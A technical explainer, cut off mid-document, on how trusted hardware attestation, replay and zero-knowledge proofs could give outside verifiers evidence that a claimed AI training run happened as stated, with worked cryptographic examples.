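# Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs as evidence that an AI training run took place

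## What a claim about a training run says, and what could back it

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights. A developer produces it by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights using a large body of data, usually on graphics processors (GPUs) in a data centre that outsiders never enter. The sequence of adjustments from the initial weights to the finished model is a training run. Outsiders mostly learn what happened in it from the developer, and some of them would like better evidence. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considered two such cases: a government that checks companies inside its borders, and countries that check one another under an agreement on AI development.

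The prover is the party that makes a claim about a training run, and the verifier is the party that needs convincing. Two technologies could give the verifier stronger evidence than the prover's word. Some recent chips can sign a statement about the software they ran, and cryptographic proofs can show that a computation produced the stated result. Comparing the two requires stating the claim exactly.

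### A run as a chain of steps

A single training step begins with a batch, a small sample of the training data. In the forward pass the program uses the current weights to compute the model's predictions for that batch. For a language model these are probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a number called the loss measures how far they miss: it is large when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An update rule, the optimizer, turns the gradient into new weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the simplest version as

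$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$ is the average loss over the batch and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Developers of large models use more elaborate optimizers such as AdamW, which keep running statistics of their own, so a real step takes in weights and optimizer state and passes both on. Each step needs the output of the one before. A run is therefore a chain with $T$ links, and in large runs $T$ is in the thousands or millions.

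The claim about the whole chain fits on one line:

$$W_T = P(W_0, D, s)$$

The final weights $W_T$ result from running program $P$ on initial weights $W_0$, data $D$ and random seed $s$. $P$ includes the model's architecture, the loss, the optimizer and every setting. The seed is a number that determines the program's random choices, such as how it shuffles the data. This is a special case of the equation Output = Program(Input) in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of trusted computing by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026).

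The equals sign in that line means "exactly" or "within a tolerance", depending on the method. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) treats training as deterministic once the record fixes all the inputs. But on ordinary GPUs, two runs of the same program rarely end in exactly the same weights, because the hardware adds small numerical noise. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore includes an irreducible noise term in its definition.

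A claim about a training run also has to cover the initial weights, $W_0$. Choi and colleagues point out that a prover can fake a run by declaring that the weights started out at their final values. The record then has almost no steps in which to find an error. More subtly, a prover can keep the steps and fake the data. Given the current weights, it can synthesise a batch whose gradient moves them in a chosen direction, for instance towards a model that already exists. Every update then follows the rules, but the account of where the model came from is false. The claim must therefore state that the initial weights and the order of the data come from a seed that the prover could not choose to suit itself, or else that $W_0$ is the output of an earlier run with its own evidence.

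### Claims that get confused

Verifying a training run can mean checking at least four different claims: that the developer followed a particular procedure, used particular data, spent a particular amount of compute, or produced a model with a particular property. One of these can easily be true without the others.

Jia and colleagues wanted to help a model's owner prove authorship against a thief, so they defined a dishonest proof as one that takes less computation to produce than the original training did. This definition is sensible against a thief, but it does little against a developer that is hiding something about its data and may be willing to use more computation than an honest run would need. Choi and colleagues therefore ask for protection against every adversary whose computation is feasible. A compute total alone also does not establish which model the run produced, though it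 may be all that a rule on training size requires.

Claims about data divide further into claims that a sample went into training and claims that it stayed out, which *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) treats separately. One genuine training step is enough to show that a document went in, but the verifier needs an account of every step back to $W_0$ to establish that it stayed out. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes an obvious way for a developer to evade this requirement by training first on its own privately scraped data, then on the trust's data, and showing only the later part.

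A claim about the finished model is the easiest to mistake for a claim about training, partly because of how systems are named. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their system a "proof of training". The trainer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves what loss those weights achieve on them. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on the number of training steps, because the proof covers none of them. Weights copied from somebody else would pass just as well. Liang and colleagues say that earlier work by Garg and colleagues proved that a committed model came from a declared algorithm on a committed dataset, and that their own system does not prove this. A proof about the finished model may still be what an auditor wants, for example to check that the model refuses harmful requests.

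Only the claim about procedure, together with its condition on $W_0$ and the data order, means "this training run took place". It also implies most of the other claims. If the equation holds, $D$ lists everything that went into the run, anyone who knows $P$ and $T$ can count the arithmetic operations, and $W_T$ is fixed and available for testing. The claim cannot cover a run that the developer never declares, which a later section discusses.

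### The tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A commitment builds on this by having the prover publish a short value that fixes some data, which the prover can open later to reveal the data. A commitment must be hiding, meaning the value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning the prover cannot open it to different data (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

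A Merkle tree commits to many items with a single hash, called the root. The prover hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only the root remains. To show later that an item belongs to the tree, the prover reveals it along with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, about twenty for a million items. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* uses such a tree for the record of a run, and the prover digitally signs the root.

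A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. A confidential GPU provides similar isolation and is used with a CPU that has a TEE. The hardware hashes the firmware and software it loads, and the resulting hash is called a measurement. An attestation is a measurement signed with a key held in the chip. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

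A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Its most important property here is soundness, which means that a verifier accepts a false claim only with negligible probability, however the prover misbehaves. Many practical systems are strictly "arguments", which are sound only against provers with feasible computing power, but nearly everyone calls them proofs. A proof of training is a zero-knowledge proof of the equation above, with commitments standing in for the weights and data.

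A training run can be checked by replay, which needs no new mathematics. The prover keeps a training transcript, which contains the data order, seeds, settings and weights saved during the run. The verifier then reruns part of the training and compares the result with the transcript.

### One small model, three kinds of evidence

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights and takes up about half a gigabyte, which is tiny by current standards. Suppose a developer claims to have used a published program to train a copy on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels.

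Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) give a working example of the chip's signature in *PAL\*M*. They trained this model on this corpus inside a confidential virtual machine (one that the CPU encrypts and isolates from its host) attached to an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. Software in the virtual machine hashed the dataset, training configuration, architecture, tokenizer and finished weights, and the Intel processor's attestation machinery signed the result together with the GPU's report. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects, without observing any training steps. It has to trust that Intel and NVIDIA built their hardware correctly, that nobody has extracted a signing key, and that the measured software trains and hashes as described. It also has to trust that nobody tampered with the machine physically, because the paper places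 attacks such as tapping the memory bus or swapping the GPU out of scope. That exclusion is fair for a cloud customer, but much less so when the prover owns the building that houses the machine and could carry out those attacks.

To back the same claim with a proof, the developer would publish commitments to $W_0$, $D$ and $W_T$, and rewrite the program as a large system of equations covering the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update of every step. It would then prove that it knows values, including all the intermediate weights, that satisfy these equations. The verifier checks a comparatively short proof and does not need to know which chips were used or trust whoever ran them. It must still trust that the underlying mathematical problems are hard, that the equations express the program the developer described, and, in some proof systems, that an initial setup was honest. If the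 program is translated into equations incorrectly, even a valid proof would not support the developer's claim.

For replay, the developer hands over the transcript with, say, a hundred saved checkpoints. The verifier picks a segment, starts from the saved weights $W_{i-1}$, trains on the stated data and gets its own $\hat{W}_i$. Choi and colleagues judge the match by the gap between the two results relative to how far the weights travelled in that segment:

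$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)} < \epsilon$$

A larger $\epsilon$ allows for more hardware noise but also more cheating. Rerunning everything would catch the most cheating, but a government that did this for every developer would have to spend as much on compute as all of them combined. The verifier therefore reruns a random sample of segments. If it reruns 10 out of 100, it has about a 90% chance of catching a developer who faked 20 of them, but only about a 10% chance of catching one who faked a single segment. The verifier can trust its own machines, but it must assume that the segments it skipped resemble those it checked and that discrepancies within the tolerance don't matter.

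Replay schemes can also rely on trust in another way. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the trainer records a fingerprint of the weights at every update in a signed chain, and a random sample of the updates is replayed. In their fast implementation, an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine produces the signatures. This rests on a fairly bold engineering assumption that the trainer, who controls everything else on the machine, cannot forge or copy that program.

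All three kinds of evidence apply to a hash or commitment for $D$. They don't establish whether the file behind it is BookCorpus, which someone has to check by inspecting the file or through a further proof.

### Integrity first, and secrecy all the same

Computer security distinguishes integrity (the computation was done as stated, on the stated inputs) from confidentiality (outsiders cannot see it). Confidential computing is mostly a product for confidentiality. According to Allen and colleagues, NVIDIA's version is aimed primarily at cloud inference, which means running finished models on rented machines. The customer there distrusts the machine's operator and wants to keep prompts and weights hidden from them.

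A claim about training reverses this. The developer who operates the machine already knows the weights and the data, so it doesn't matter to a verifier if the developer can read the memory. The verifier needs assurance that the developer can't alter the computation or fake the report. The only secret that matters to the verifier is the chip's signing key, because anyone who reads it can sign anything. Proofs also separate integrity from secrecy. Soundness provides integrity, while secrecy is an extra property that some systems leave out. Allen and colleagues note that many blockchain products sold as "zk" use short proofs of correctness and hide nothing.

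Developers will not publish the program, data, seed and checkpoints that would let anyone with enough GPUs replay a training run, because they want to keep their weights and data secret. The weights are the product, and Shavit observes that copying them may be undetectable and that consumer hardware may be enough to run them. Data can be a trade secret, or contain personal information that a model has memorised and can leak. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that verifiers are often not allowed to examine weights or data directly, to protect the developer's intellectual property. Regulators meanwhile press for more openness, and Balan and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as the main example. The evidence therefore has to assure the verifier that the run happened as claimed without revealing the developer's secrets, which rules out plain replay by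 an outsider for most commercial models.

There are three positions on how to back a claim about a training run. One is that confidential GPUs should attest to the run, because signing a report takes little work compared with training and trusting a few chip makers is acceptable. Another is that only a zero-knowledge proof is enough, because the party with the most reason to cheat has physical control of the chips. The third is to combine them, with a small trusted component and spot checks on the rest. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes such a design for privacy-preserving training, in which a protected program on the CPU hands the heavy gradient work to an ordinary GPU and recomputes a random part of it.

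## The case for attestation by confidential GPUs

A developer that wants signed evidence of a training run can keep most of its existing training code. Confidential virtual machines run ordinary operating systems, and AI applications need no changes to run in NVIDIA's confidential mode, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. Chantasantitam and colleagues built their system, PAL\*M, on PyTorch and the Hugging Face libraries, which are standard training tools. The developer also doesn't need to rewrite the program as equations or set aside a second group of GPUs to replay the run.

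The chips are also already on sale. NVIDIA introduced the mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out machines that support it. The mode slows training somewhat, mainly where data passes between CPU and GPU (a later section gives the figures), but signing adds very little time. When Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, the run took 6.7 hours and the signed reports took 1.1 seconds. Signing would take about as long after a run of several months, whereas the work of a cryptographic proof grows with every training step. Any number of verifiers can then check the signatures without further help from the developer.

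So the evidence is cheap for anyone who accepts the hardware. Whether it is good evidence depends on what the signature covers.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses in each GPU at manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A chain of certificates links that certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate. Intel and AMD certify keys for their processors in a similar way.

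When the GPU starts, it goes through secure boot, in which each stage checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. On an H100 the sequence passes through three small processors inside the GPU: the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip's resources, and SEC2, which NVIDIA designed for confidential mode. If an administrator loads modified firmware, it will fail these checks. But secure boot accepts any firmware NVIDIA has signed, so an administrator could still install an old version with a known vulnerability. The GPU therefore also measures its firmware and security settings. During boot it derives a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports, and uses the identity key to certify it.

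The training program starts on the CPU, inside a confidential virtual machine. In Intel's version, TDX, a trusted component called the TDX module hashes the virtual machine's initial contents as it creates the machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host does not have. AMD's SEV-SNP works similarly.

Next, the GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the GSP use a standard protocol called SPDM to agree on a shared secret, then derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts each batch of data and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU copies the batch into a protected region of its own memory, which can take up about 90% of the total, and decrypts it there. Anyone tapping the connection between the CPU and GPU sees only ciphertext, and counters on each channel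 make the GPU reject replayed ciphertext.

Both chips can now produce reports. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records. On the CPU, the TDX module produces a report and the processor attaches an authentication code to it. An Intel program called the quoting enclave then checks the authentication code and signs the report, producing a quote.

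Gu and colleagues describe how a verifier checks the GPU's report. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root. The driver supplies the other certificates, but the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It then downloads the measurements expected for that version of the driver and firmware from another NVIDIA service and compares them with those in the report. A verifier checks the CPU's quote against Intel's certificates and expected values in much the same way, so it must trust the keys and online services of both NVIDIA and Intel.

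### Why the GPU's report depends on the CPU

A verifier who received only the GPU's report would learn that a genuine NVIDIA chip was running approved firmware in confidential mode, but nothing about the training program. The report covers the GPU's firmware and settings, not the calculations that the driver on the CPU sends to it during the run. An attacker who controlled that driver could make a genuine GPU carry out whatever calculations they chose.

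The encrypted session also depends on the CPU's protection. Without it, an administrator could read the copy of the session keys in the virtual machine's memory and impersonate the driver. The software that checks the GPU's certificates also runs in the virtual machine, at least in the flow that Gu and colleagues describe. An outsider can trust the result of that check only if the CPU's quote shows which software performed it. Gu and colleagues state that NVIDIA's confidential mode cannot operate without a confidential virtual machine.

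Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, describe an experimental design for another AI chip, the IPU, that attests training without trusting the CPU. Graphcore's compiler sets in advance what every core will compute and when data will move, and the board has its own root of trust, which can attest to the task that the IPU is running. On a GPU, they point out, the host's runtime and driver stay in full control of execution and so need some degree of trust. The IPU design's added security slowed standard training workloads by less than 5%. But it was a prototype on a development board, with exposed links between its chips, and Vaswani and colleagues wrote that significant work remained before production.

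For a verifier of training runs, this means the CPU is more vulnerable to attack than the GPU. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection undermines the evidence about the GPU's work even if NVIDIA's chip has no flaw. A later section covers physical attacks on these CPU protections.

### What the launch measurement misses

The TDX module hashes the virtual machine when it creates it, before the training data is loaded and training begins. The standard quote therefore shows only that a certain operating system and certain programs started on a genuine processor. The GPU's report adds the GPU's firmware and settings. A developer could start the same image on two different datasets and get the same measurement both times.

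The contents of the machine can also change after launch. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters. An administrator with full Kubernetes privileges can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine as its most powerful user. Encryption does not prevent this, because the command arrives through a permitted interface. The launch measurement stays the same whatever the administrator does. In the paper's scenario, the administrator works for a cloud company and might steal a customer's data. If the developer is the prover, the administrator works for the developer and could replace the weights halfway through training.

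### Binding the data to the quote

A program in the measured image can hash everything the run reads and produces, and the processor can then sign those hashes. TDX supports this because its report has a field that software in the virtual machine can fill, and the signature on the quote covers that field. A verifier who trusts the hardware can therefore confirm which image was loaded, and relies on the program in that image for the accuracy of the hashes.

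*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) includes a small test of this kind of binding with a TPM, a security chip found in many computers. The experimenters had the TPM sign the hash of an AI agent's made-up output together with a fresh nonce. Verification failed when they substituted another output or presented the old quote in answer to a new nonce. According to the paper, the signature links an output to the attested state of a machine but doesn't show that it was the only possible output, since rerunning the agent can't be expected to reproduce it. This link is enough for a claim about a training run. The attested record refers to the weights that the machine actually produced, hardware noise included, so the verifier doesn't need the tolerance that replay requires.

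PAL\*M applies the idea to training. It puts hashes of the run's inputs and finished model in the report field, along with the operation's name and a challenge, which for training should be a timestamp. It also adds the GPU's report to the measurements. In the threat model, the attacker controls the host machine, its disks and its network. Physical attacks, denial of service and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) are out of scope.

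The dataset is the difficult part. Large datasets don't fit in memory, so training libraries leave them on disk and read records in random order as needed. The disk belongs to the attacker. If the program hashed the file at the start and read the records later, the developer could swap them in between. Hashing each record as it arrives closes that gap, but an ordinary running hash would then give a different result for every random order, and the verifier would have nothing to compare it with. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which does not depend on order:

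$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b}$$

Here $h(b)$ turns a record $b$ into a large number, $M_b$ is the number of times the record occurs, and the multiplication is done in a finite field (with a 2,048-bit prime in their implementation). Since the order of factors does not change a product, every shuffle of the same records gives the same hash. Before hashing each record, the program joins it to the index it requested, which guards against the disk returning record 7 when the program requested record 12. The method works only if the run reads every record exactly once. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for runs that use part of a dataset.

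A multiset hash is designed to be the same regardless of the order in which training used the records, but that order affects the model. The verifier has to work out the order from the program and the seed, so the configuration must contain the seed.

All this hashing added 2.3 seconds to the GPT-2 run when the data was in memory. Keeping the data on disk cut the dataset's memory use from 2.7 gigabytes to 0.04, but hashing then added about 24 minutes to a 401-minute run. Hashing takes an almost constant time of around 2.4 milliseconds per record, whatever happens to the record afterwards. GPT-2 spent 43 milliseconds of computation on each record. In the fine-tuning test with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, computation took 311 milliseconds per record, and hashing took less than 1% of the time. These results suggest that hashing data takes a smaller share of the time as models grow.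 The share is much larger for light work. When counting word lengths in a dataset, for example, hashing from disk took over 40% of the total time, though an alternative hash based on elliptic curves roughly halved that figure.

These percentages compare PAL\*M with a machine already in confidential mode, so they exclude the overhead of that mode. They were also measured on one GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues say their hashes could be combined across many machines, but they leave attested distributed training to future work, including what happens when some machines are corrupt.

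They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a protocol, and found none within the threat model. This is useful evidence about the message exchange, but the check does not cover the Python code that does the hashing, and the Tamarin model treats the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit.

### Linking the checkpoints

A system that only runs a finished model can hash it once. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the program hashes the weights at startup and uses that hash in every later attestation. During training, the weights change at every step, and a long run will also stop and restart, usually after a hardware fault. When it restarts, the program loads a checkpoint from a disk that the developer controls. PAL\*M hashes the inputs and final model of a training run but not the checkpoints, so it would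 have to be extended to cover a run that spans several sessions.

The pieces for it exist. PAL\*M's record for fine-tuning includes a hash of the model that went in and a hash of the model that came out, and Chantasantitam and colleagues note that a verifier can join such records into chains. The same form would work between checkpoints. For session $k$ the machine would sign

$$r_k = \mathrm{Sign}\big(m,\; g,\; c_k,\; h(C),\; h(D_k),\; h(W_{k-1}),\; h(W_k)\big)$$

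where $m$ is the measurement of the virtual machine, $g$ the GPU's report, $c_k$ the challenge, $C$ the configuration, $D_k$ the data used in that session, and $W_{k-1}$ and $W_k$ the checkpoints at its start and end, including the optimizer state. The verifier checks that every session begins with the hash on which the previous one ended, and that the first begins with weights the program drew from the seed. A developer who edited a checkpoint while the run was paused would break the chain.

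Hashing checkpoints would take time too. PAL\*M took about 27 seconds to produce the hashes for a single question to Llama-3.1-8B, and presumably spent nearly all of that time on the 15-gigabyte model. At that speed, hashing a hundred checkpoints of the same size would take 45 minutes. Including optimizer state would make the hashing take several times longer, but that would still be short compared with the time needed to train such a model from scratch.

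### Guarding the program after launch

EnclaveX, built by Schambach and colleagues, addresses the other gap, an administrator who enters the machine after launch. The user writes a policy stating which programs may run, and a service running in its own TEE holds it. When a confidential virtual machine starts, a kernel module, a small component of the operating system that is included in the launch measurement, obtains the CPU and GPU reports and sends them to the service. If the reports pass its checks, the service issues a signing key. The module then hashes the AI application as it runs, signs the hash and sends it to the service, which releases the keys that decrypt the data only if the hash matches the policy. An administrator who opens a command line in the machine finds no keys, and the system disables the functions that would let him dump the application's memory.

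The stated threat model is broader than PAL\*M's because the attacker can physically probe memory as well as control the host and the network. It excludes side-channel and denial-of-service attacks.

Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for attesting an Intel virtual machine together with an H200, and 0.015 seconds more for attesting the application. They report a standard deviation ten times as large as the second figure, so one of those two numbers is probably a misprint. The check they timed was incomplete. They skipped verifying Intel's signature because their pre-production processor had a different Intel root key, and they ignored some of the H200's measurements because their software didn't recognise them. The attested application did nothing except exit. Their speed tests used an already trained language model and showed no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential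 virtual machine. The design is meant to cover training too, but they did not test that.

EnclaveX and PAL\*M complement each other as evidence about training, because EnclaveX hashes the application and PAL\*M hashes the inputs and outputs. However, EnclaveX protects a user from an administrator, and the user writes the policy. A developer that wants to prove something about its own run is both user and administrator, so the verifier would have to write the policy or at least see it.

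### An attested training record

The record below, for the same GPT-2 run, contains the fields that PAL\*M signs, plus the starting weights and checkpoints that a longer run would need.

| Field | A lie it would expose |
|---|---|
| CPU's signature and certificates | The developer made up the report on an ordinary machine |
| Measurement of the virtual machine | The program hashed BookCorpus but trained on other text |
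| GPU's report | The GPU had confidential mode switched off, or ran firmware with a known hole |
| Timestamp or challenge | The record comes from an earlier run |
| Name of the operation | The developer fine-tuned an existing model and called it training from scratch |
| Hash of the configuration, with the seed | The run used more steps or another learning rate than declared |
| Hashes of architecture and tokenizer | The model was larger than declared |
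| Hash of the starting weights | The weights had already been through undeclared training |
| Hash of the dataset | Somebody added, removed or altered documents |
| Hashes of the checkpoints | The developer swapped in other weights during a pause |
| Hash of the final weights | The model on offer is not the one that came out of the run |

Most of the table depends on its second row, because if the verifier has not examined the program in the virtual machine, the remaining hashes are just numbers reported by an unknown program. The verifier needs the source code and a way to build an image from it that has the same measurement. The program also has to be free of bugs that the developer could exploit after launch, for instance with a checkpoint file that takes over the software that loads it. The image contains a whole operating system and a machine learning library, so the verifier has to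 be confident about a lot of code.

To catch a lie, the verifier also needs something to compare the hash with. PAL\*M assumes that a trusted authority supplies reference values. A secret dataset may have no reference value, but the developer can run a second attested program on the same data, and the matching hash shows that both records concern the same dataset. PAL\*M does this for statistics about a dataset, and a program that searched the data for prohibited material could work the same way.

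The hash of the final weights can also link the training record to tests of the model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a TEE runs an auditor's test code on a model and signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model and the audit to the result. If the model's hash matches the last entry in the training record, the verifier knows both how the model was trained and how it scored. The record does not show how many other runs the developer tried before choosing this one.

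### What outsiders know of NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA has published only part of the design behind the GPU's attestation report. Gu and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, reconstructed as much as they could from patents, talks, forum posts and experiments on H100s. The only open-source component was the kernel driver, which they modified to record what passed through it. Some questions about attestation remained open, including which processor generates the report. NVIDIA's patents name SEC2, while an NVIDIA presentation points to the Foundation Security Processor. The software that launches calculations on the GPU is closed-source, and Gu and colleagues describe their account of how confidential mode protects that stage as speculation.

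Several of the weaknesses researchers have found in confidential GPUs leak information, which matters less to a verifier than to a cloud customer. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP but leaves the headers and the table of memory addresses readable to the host. The table's first entry is its own address, which makes the table easy to find in memory. Large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones, so an observer can learn something from timing. Confidential mode hides nearly all of the GPU's control registers from the host, but a scan still read non-zero values from 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations, and no public document explains what these are for.

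Two findings bear on whether the developer could change the computation. An attacker on the host can alter the pointers that both sides use to find the next command, and so might reorder, repeat or drop commands to the GSP. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it sends its job-completion signals unprotected, and an attacker could change them. Gu and colleagues at first treated a related attack, on the queue that feeds SEC2, as only denial of service, but in a later version of the paper they say it could "partially undermine execution integrity". The commands are signed or protected by authenticated encryption, so the attacker cannot write new ones. Dropping or repeating genuine commands seems unlikely to steer a model's weights in a chosen direction and more likely to cause a crash. This is a guess, because Gu and colleagues describe a possibility rather than a worked-out attack.

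The later version also covers machines with several GPUs. On Hopper, NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between CPU and GPU but not the traffic over NVLink, the fast direct links between GPUs, because encryption would slow it too much. When a model trains on several GPUs, its gradients therefore travel over these links unencrypted. Gu and colleagues expected NVLink encryption to come with the next generation, Blackwell.

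Gu and colleagues recommended that NVIDIA encrypt the exposed headers and pointers and disguise the timing, and asked it to explain the readable registers and SEC2's inability to encrypt. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security response team, but the paper does not include a response from the company. It describes one improvement in newer drivers, which sign the commands that erase GPU memory with a separate key instead of reusing a key from another task, as older drivers did. The paper does not say whether their report contributed to this change.

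## The case for zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier who relies on a cryptographic proof doesn't need NVIDIA's design documents, because the proof doesn't depend on a chip's signature. The developer publishes the proof as a file, and the verifier checks it with a short program. A false claim will almost certainly fail the check, even if the developer owns the building, has opened every chip in it and designed the chips itself.

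*Sable* (2026), a paper on proving the output of language models, lists four kinds of evidence about a computation: trusted hardware, re-execution by others, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proofs. It argues that only a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and that anyone can check a proof at any later time without the weights. In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues contrast proofs with audits. An auditor is paid by the developer and might be coerced, and the developer may not want to show its model even to an auditor. A proof lets the public check for themselves. It can also show facts about the data, such as the demographic mix of photographs used for face recognition, without disclosing the data.

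Checking a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation, as Allen and colleagues note, and can take seconds or less. Garg and colleagues accepted a check of a few minutes in their system because it allowed a faster prover and a verifier checks a model's training only once. The developer does nearly all the work, and a later section gives the figures.

The work of proving starts with a single training step and ends by joining all the steps into one short proof.

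### A gradient step as equations

The equations use a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ with arithmetic modulo a prime $p$. Real systems use large primes, but this example uses 97. Values at the top of the range represent negative numbers, so −7 becomes 90.

The smallest possible model has one weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ from an input $x$. If the correct answer is $y$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$, the gradient is $(wx-y)x$. With a learning rate of 1/8, one training step becomes:

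$$
\begin{aligned}
u &= w\,x \\
e &= u - y \\
g &= e\,x \\
g &= 8q + r \\
w' &= w - q
\end{aligned}
$$

The fourth line divides the gradient by 8 and rounds down to get $q$, leaving remainder $r$. For $w=5$, $x=2$ and $y=4$, the prediction is 10, the error is 6 and the gradient is 12, so $q=1$, $r=4$ and the new weight is 4. The commitments fix $w$, $x$, $y$ and $w'$, and the developer proves that it knows values for the remaining variables that make every line true.

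These five equations are not enough. A dishonest developer could set $q=50$ and $r=0$, because $8 \times 50 = 400$, which equals 12 modulo 97. All five equations would still hold, but the new weight would be 52 instead of 4. The system also needs range checks, for instance that $r$ lies between 0 and 7 and $q$ between −5 and 5. Then $8q+r$ lies between −40 and 47, a range of fewer than 97 integers, so two different answers cannot be equal modulo 97.

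*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how two production frameworks, ezkl and zkml, do this for the inference of whole models. The frameworks compile each operation into a reusable block of equations called a gadget. They divide with a quotient and a range-checked remainder, as above. For functions such as sigmoid, which addition and multiplication can't express directly, they precompute a table of inputs and outputs, and the equations require each input-output pair to appear in the table. People often call the finished system of equations a circuit.

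### Why checking costs less than computing

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, but checking a claimed product takes far fewer. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found the standard method in the 1970s. To check that $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random vector $z$, computes $Bz$ and then $A(Bz)$, and compares the result with $Cz$. This requires three matrix-vector products, or $3n^2$ multiplications in total. For $n = 4096$, that is about 1,365 times fewer than multiplying the matrices again.

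Suppose, modulo 97,

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad
B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad
C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The last entry of $C$ is wrong and should be 50. The verifier draws $z=(2,9)$. Then $Bz=(64,86)$ and $A(Bz)=(236,536)$, which reduces to $(42,51)$. But $Cz$ reduces to $(42,60)$, so the verifier rejects. This error would pass only if the second entry of $z$ were 0, which has probability 1/97. In general, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$, which is less than one in a quintillion for a prime $p$ near $2^{61}$. The developer has to commit to $C$ before the verifier draws $z$, since otherwise the developer could choose errors that pass the check for that $z$.

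Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, which for a training run means the weights. The sumcheck protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan avoids this. It proves claims of the form

$$H = \sum_{b_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{b_v \in \{0,1\}} g(b_1, \ldots, b_v)$$

where $g$ is a polynomial of low degree. In each round the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum over all the later variables. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then replaces the variable with a random number. The polynomial's value at that number becomes the next claim. After $v$ rounds the whole sum has shrunk to a single value of $g$ at a random point.

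For example, the top left entry of $AB$, which is $1 \times 5 + 2 \times 7 = 19$, can be checked in one round. The expression $1+t$ gives the first row of $A$ at $t=0$ and $t=1$, and $5+2t$ gives the first column of $B$, so the prover sends their product, $5+7t+2t^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 14, which add to 19. The verifier then picks $t=10$, where the polynomial equals 275, or 81 modulo 97. The verifier still has to confirm that the two expressions equal 11 and 25 at that point. A prover who claimed 20 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the verifier would catch the false claim with probability at least 95/97.

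A sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. If $g$ has degree at most $d$ in each variable, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most $vd/p$. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) calls the protocol a foundation of modern proof systems but reports that the prover's part has become a bottleneck.

### From one operation to a whole run

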